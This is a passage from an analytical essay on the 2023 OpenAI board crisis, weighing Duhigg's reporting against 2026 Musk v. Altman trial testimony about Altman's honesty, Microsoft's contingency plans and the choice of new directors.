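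The testimony also raises doubts about the quality of the directors' evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati. Sutskever had repeated what she told him about several colleagues without asking them, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's complaint about a skipped safety review, had gone through the joint safety board. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

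He also thought the directors had rushed, and he blamed their inexperience "in board matters". The person speaking for Altman's side had told Duhigg something similar two years earlier. Nobody asked Altman for his answer before the vote because the directors needed surprise, but that doesn't explain why nobody checked the memo with the employees it named.

Sutskever had grievances of his own. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities in October 2023, and his memo includes a section on Jakub Pachocki, a researcher Altman had promoted. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. These grievances are a reason to want evidence beyond his word for the accusations, though they don't make the accusations false.

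Sutskever's testimony complicates Duhigg's account of the attempt to remove Toner. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed her leaving the board, and Sutskever expressed support for it "at least at one point", so some of the support Altman described was real.

It also makes the alleged remark about McCauley more important. If Altman could count on Brockman and Sutskever, he had three votes and needed one more. A director who believed McCauley had also agreed would have thought the matter was settled.

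Sutskever's account also fits badly with a popular explanation, that directors connected with effective altruism fired Altman to slow AI down. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". But Sutskever had wanted Altman out for his own reasons, and he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before that autumn. Zvi concludes from the deposition that the dispute was about lying and management, and mostly not about safety.

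The directors' concerns about honesty and safety are hard to separate completely. Sutskever wrote in the memos that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", and several of the complaints concerned what Altman had said about safety reviews. The evidence suggests that the directors were not reacting to a sudden alarm about a particular model, but it doesn't show that they regarded honesty and safety as unrelated.

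### Testimony at the 2026 trial

The jury in Musk v. Altman heard from Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever in May 2026. In a video deposition, Toner repeated that there had been "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She also repeated under oath her claim about ChatGPT and said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

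McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said they had heard about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. McCauley would know whether she ever said that Toner had to go, but The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony doesn't mention that conversation, so the most specific allegation about the lobbying still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

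Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She was describing how he treated executives, and Duhigg's source accused him of doing the same with the directors. But Murati should not count as independent support for Sutskever's memo, since she had supplied so much of it.

She also wanted a different outcome from Sutskever. Khaleej Times reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. It seems odd to give a board evidence against someone and then ask it to justify firing him. She may have hoped that the directors would restrain Altman and been surprised when they dismissed him. Or she may have changed her mind once the company looked likely to collapse, which she said she feared at the time.

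Altman took the stand on 12 May and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk's lawyer told him that all four witnesses had testified that he lied to or misled them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree.

### The Farrow and Marantz investigation

Farrow and Marantz had published their *New Yorker* investigation of Altman's whole career a month earlier, in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that they drew on Sutskever's memos and on documents by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. They put Sutskever's material at about seventy pages, more than the 52 cited in his deposition, probably because their figure includes the complaints about Brockman.

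A private offer Altman made when he became chief executive helps to explain why directors distrusted him before anyone had read Toner's paper. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. Brockman called this informal and "purely altruistic", but the directors, whose job was to decide who ran OpenAI, were alarmed when they learned of it.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that the directors pressed Altman in a call after the firing to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying it. If he said it, he may have been admitting to the pattern or refusing to argue about it.

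IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Murati told the magazine she stood by what she had shared with the board. OpenAI dismissed much of the piece as old events retold through "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes" from people with agendas. Zvi, who is critical of Altman's honesty, found the piece mostly fair but thought some passages were written to make Altman look suspicious.

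Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in the memos. They describe incidents in which Altman offered two people the same job, or told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. The directors gave no example when they fired him, perhaps partly because any one incident would have looked too minor to justify the decision.

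## Altman's return and the first reactions to the article

In Duhigg's account, which The Statesman quotes, Satya Nadella called Adam D'Angelo on the day of the firing and pressed him for details. D'Angelo answered only that Altman hadn't been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", the phrase the board used in its public announcement, and Nadella hung up in frustration. The article adds that Microsoft owned nearly half of OpenAI's commercial arm, so "surely he should have been consulted on such a decision".

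That sentence gives Nadella's opinion without attributing it to him, so a reader could take it for Duhigg's. It does seem to record Nadella's view accurately. In 2026 he told the jury that a director should have contacted him first, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports. But the complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft soon said that it owned no stake in OpenAI, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. OpenAI did depend on Microsoft's servers, though, and it was imprudent of the directors to have nothing to tell Nadella when he called.

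Accounts differ on how much warning Microsoft got. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) repeated an Axios report that Microsoft executives had learned of the firing one minute before the public did. Duhigg wrote that they had twenty minutes. According to the court exhibits that GeekWire examined, Mira Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon, and the announcement went online immediately afterwards. Duhigg's figure is much closer to that timeline than Axios's. The directors had told Murati the night before, and Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

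### Microsoft's three plans

The article says Microsoft executives outlined three possible responses on a video call with Nadella. Plan A was to steady OpenAI by supporting Murati, then work with her to see whether the board might reverse its decision or at least explain it. Plan B was to use Microsoft's "considerable leverage" to bring Altman back and replace some of the directors. Under Plan C, Microsoft would hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

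Microsoft's public position moved from supporting Mira Murati (Plan A in Duhigg's account) to hiring Altman (Plan C), and ended with supporting his return to OpenAI (Plan B). In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said on Friday that the company remained committed "to Mira and the team". On Sunday night he was "extremely excited" that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group, but he also looked forward to working with Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new chief executive. By Tuesday night Altman was going back to OpenAI, and Nadella was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board".

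In private, the plans overlapped. GeekWire reports that Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask if he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, Nadella passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and would file them when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then put money into it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

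The American Bazaar reports from the trial that Microsoft had finished the legal work within 24 hours of the firing. Smith's message reached Altman about 32 hours after the announcement, so either the message came some hours after the work was done or 24 hours is a rounded figure. By then Microsoft had a set of documents, but a working laboratory would have taken much longer.

Hiring OpenAI's staff would also have been expensive. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The estimate was that high mostly because Microsoft would have had to match their pay and unvested shares. He said hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave for a competitor. At the trial, he said Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band".

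This supports the order in which Duhigg listed the plans. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) reversed that order, with the hiring as Plan A and Altman's return to OpenAI as an acceptable Plan B. Axios described Microsoft's public position accurately enough, but what Duhigg's sources told him was closer to what Nadella later said under oath.

There is less evidence about Plan B. An article in Fortune (2023) that Sunday pointed out that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power and withhold the next instalment of its money. OpenAI might have had a good legal case against him, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before the case reached court. According to Fortune (2023), Forbes had reported the day before that other investors wanted Microsoft to join them in a threat of that sort. The texts GeekWire describes contain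 no such threat. Fortune did report that Microsoft joined the investors on Saturday in pushing for Altman's return, whereas Nadella has denied demanding it. Both could be true, since Microsoft could have pushed for his return without demanding it, and it hardly needed to make an explicit threat when it supplied all of OpenAI's servers.

### How far Microsoft caused the reversal

OpenAI's staff began to revolt before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned on Friday night. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. On Saturday The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to step down and restore Altman, but had then wavered. If that is right, the directors were close to giving in a full day before Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman.

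But the announcement changed the risk employees took by threatening to quit. On Saturday the alternative to OpenAI was a start-up that Altman and Brockman were reportedly pitching to investors. By Monday morning it was Microsoft, and employees said in a letter that they would follow Altman there unless the board resigned. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed it by then, Fortune reported, and the count kept rising through the day.

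The signatures are poor evidence on whether the firing was justified. The employees had not seen the directors' evidence, and Marcus noted that they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Keeping Altman out might have cost many of them a great deal of money. They may have sincerely wanted him back, but they would probably have had reason to sign whether or not the firing was justified.

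In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi argues that Altman won because he was willing to destroy OpenAI and the directors were not. Microsoft's offer made that position much easier for Altman to hold, because if OpenAI collapsed, he could continue the same work with many of the same people, still using Microsoft's computers. The directors would be left with a charity that controlled very little.

In interviews on Monday, Nadella also said he could accept Altman at Microsoft or back at OpenAI, but not OpenAI's existing board and governance. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2023). After that, the directors could not keep their seats and expect good relations with Microsoft, OpenAI's only supplier of computing power.

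The revolt might well have forced some kind of deal even without Microsoft. Before Sunday night, the directors could still have gambled that a few hundred people would stay at OpenAI once tempers cooled. Microsoft's offer made that very unlikely, which was probably the company's largest contribution. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) credits Microsoft with a "key behind-the-scenes role" in Altman's return and in the changes to OpenAI's governance.

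### Vetting the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman was negotiating with the board through Shear and texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. Most of the names were hidden in an early version of the thread, but GeekWire reports that the trial revealed many of them.

Altman asked whether one candidate "would be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No". Scott's answer on Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, was "strong no" and then "Strong strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Scott had no such worry about Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix, and mentioned in her favour that she had served on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

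Most of the people suggested for OpenAI's board were business executives, such as the former chief operating officer of Airbnb and the former chief executive of Xerox. Scott suggested himself, but said he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He said the board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

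In the evening Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Smith did not like the plan, writing that Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and that it would leave Altman's future in Summers' hands. Altman said he would accept it, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board, even though it held no seat there. They used it to support their claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

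Nadella was right about the formal position, and the outcome partly supports him. Smith's objection did not keep Summers off the board, and D'Angelo stayed, though he had voted for the firing and had given Nadella an unhelpful answer on the phone. Microsoft would presumably have chosen differently if it had been in control. But neither of the people Nadella opposed got a seat in the settlement, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, joined the board the following March. She had run the Gates Foundation and was an obvious candidate on her own merits, so it is unclear how much his recommendation counted. GeekWire calls the exchange "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems about right, though the veto sometimes failed.

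Altman's role in choosing the new board was at least as awkward as Microsoft's. The new directors would oversee an investigation into his conduct and decide whether he kept his job, yet he was helping to choose them and checking the names with Microsoft, an investor that badly wanted him back. Even if neither he nor Microsoft broke any rule, the new board started out less independent of both than the old one had been.

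Musk's side also used Nadella's remark on the journalist Kara Swisher's podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella testified that he had been referring to the technology. His point was that Microsoft could have carried on even if OpenAI had imploded, which was true and gave him most of his bargaining power.

After the settlement, Microsoft pressed for a non-voting observer's seat on the board and got one. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed it.

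### What Microsoft knew about the board's reasons

The people at Microsoft who called the firing stupid had very little information. In an email, Scott attributed the firing to Sutskever's discontent over Pachocki's rise at OpenAI. The grievance was real, but Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and a quarrel between two researchers doesn't explain why the three independent directors voted to remove him.

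By his own account, Nadella knew no more about the firing in 2026. He told the jury that the board's handling of it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". He had talked to directors and got no clear answers, and he mentioned that there may have been some "jealousies". This closely resembles Scott's explanation, and Nadella may have been remembering it. His view that safety was not the problem was therefore something of a guess when he was vetting directors, although Shear had said much the same in public and the WilmerHale lawyers later agreed.

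Murati could not have helped him much. According to Zvi's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, the directors did not tell her why they had fired Altman even as they asked her to replace him. They kept quiet largely to protect her, because so much of their evidence had come from her. If Hagey is right, Microsoft's Plan A relied on getting an explanation through the one executive whom the directors were trying to shield by not giving one. (Zvi points out that this is no reason to have kept it from Murati herself.)

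The directors were largely to blame for Microsoft's ignorance, but that ignorance still limited what Duhigg could learn from the company. The exhibits and testimony support his Microsoft sources well on what they did themselves. Those sources were in no position to judge the directors' motives, though, and the article seems least reliable where it does so. Zvi's *AI #41* quotes Duhigg as writing that it was hard to say whether the directors were "more terrified of sentient computers or of Altman going rogue", and that they then "decided to go rogue themselves", with a "misguided faith that Microsoft would accede to their uprising".

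Later testimony gives little support to the idea that fear of sentient computers drove the directors. The claim that they expected Microsoft to understand is harder to assess. Singh (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided*, repeats it without saying who made it. It may be well founded, since Duhigg had at least one source who knew about the board's discussions. Zvi saw no evidence for it either way and presumed that the directors had not known how Microsoft would react.

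### How readers took the article

News outlets mostly took one of two stories from the article. The Indian agency report in Lokmat Times and The Statesman focused on Microsoft, describing Nadella's shock, the executives' anger and the three plans. Singh's article for Business Today told the same story and added that Nadella still made time for the Cricket World Cup match between India and Australia. Singh also wrote, incorrectly, that Microsoft finally opted to hire Altman five days after the firing. Nadella had announced the hire after two days, and by the fifth Altman was back at OpenAI.

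The Decoder focused on the power struggle over Helen Toner's board seat and mentioned Microsoft only near the end, as one of the pressures that brought Altman back. The newsletter NextDraft warmly recommended Duhigg's article on the day it appeared and told readers that it was "not about the hiring/firing stuff". That fairly describes most of the article, though few of the people who wrote about it seem to have read it that way.

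Marcus thought the article fitted a "dull, un-conspiratorial theory" that the directors had fired Altman for the reason they gave. He argued that the settlement supported it too. Altman had given up his board seat, accepted that Brockman would lose his, and agreed to an investigation. D'Angelo had stayed on the board, and Altman had publicly defended him. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded so much if there had been no legitimate complaint against him.

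The settlement is weaker evidence than Marcus supposed. Altman's texts show that he accepted terms he thought were "bullshit" because he wanted to end the crisis, and he might have done so even if he was innocent. Marcus's main conclusion now has better support than this argument, since four witnesses have said under oath that Altman was dishonest.

Gwern, who had argued since 22 November that Altman was seeking control of the board, took the article as confirmation. Zvi summarises Gwern's later, fuller theory, which holds that Altman had taken no equity and let the board drift when OpenAI was a very different company, but changed his mind when it began to look like a technology giant and tried to take back control. Zvi objected that this theory, like every other, did not explain why the directors refused to explain themselves.

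Zvi was also the article's sharpest critic. He called it a "puff piece" about Scott and Murati and said he had learned little from most of it. He thought Duhigg had "clearly fully bought into" the idea that releasing software in stages was the safe way to develop AI. In the article, Duhigg worried about everyday faults such as Copilot making things up, but treated possible catastrophe from much more powerful systems as a background matter that occasionally made people behave oddly.

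The passage on Altman's dealings with the directors impressed Zvi far more. He thought it confirmed earlier reports more explicitly than anything else he had seen, and he read the "ham-fisted" remark as a "secondhand confession". That goes too far, because the same source denied that Altman had tried to manipulate anyone. But the phrase about going rogue angered Zvi. He thought Altman was the one who had gone rogue, by misleading the directors to take control of the board, and that they had done their duty by firing him.

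Criticism of the article's framing is otherwise hard to find. Most of those who disliked what had happened were arguing about Altman or the board, and used the article as evidence for their side. Even people sympathetic to the directors thought the board had handled the announcement badly. John David Pressman, whom Zvi quotes, said that a dishonest campaign against Toner would be reason enough to fire Altman, but he found the board's vague press release and its wavering over Altman's return unacceptable. Zvi would have preferred the directors to explain from the start what had happened, at least to key players.

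Nobody seems to have defended Duhigg against Zvi in any detail. A reasonable defence of the pages on Copilot is that he was writing about software already in use in offices, where an invented fact in a document is a more immediate danger than a future superintelligence. This defence does not apply to the claim that the directors went rogue. They had used a power that OpenAI's bylaws gave them, and one of Duhigg's sources had told him why they used it.
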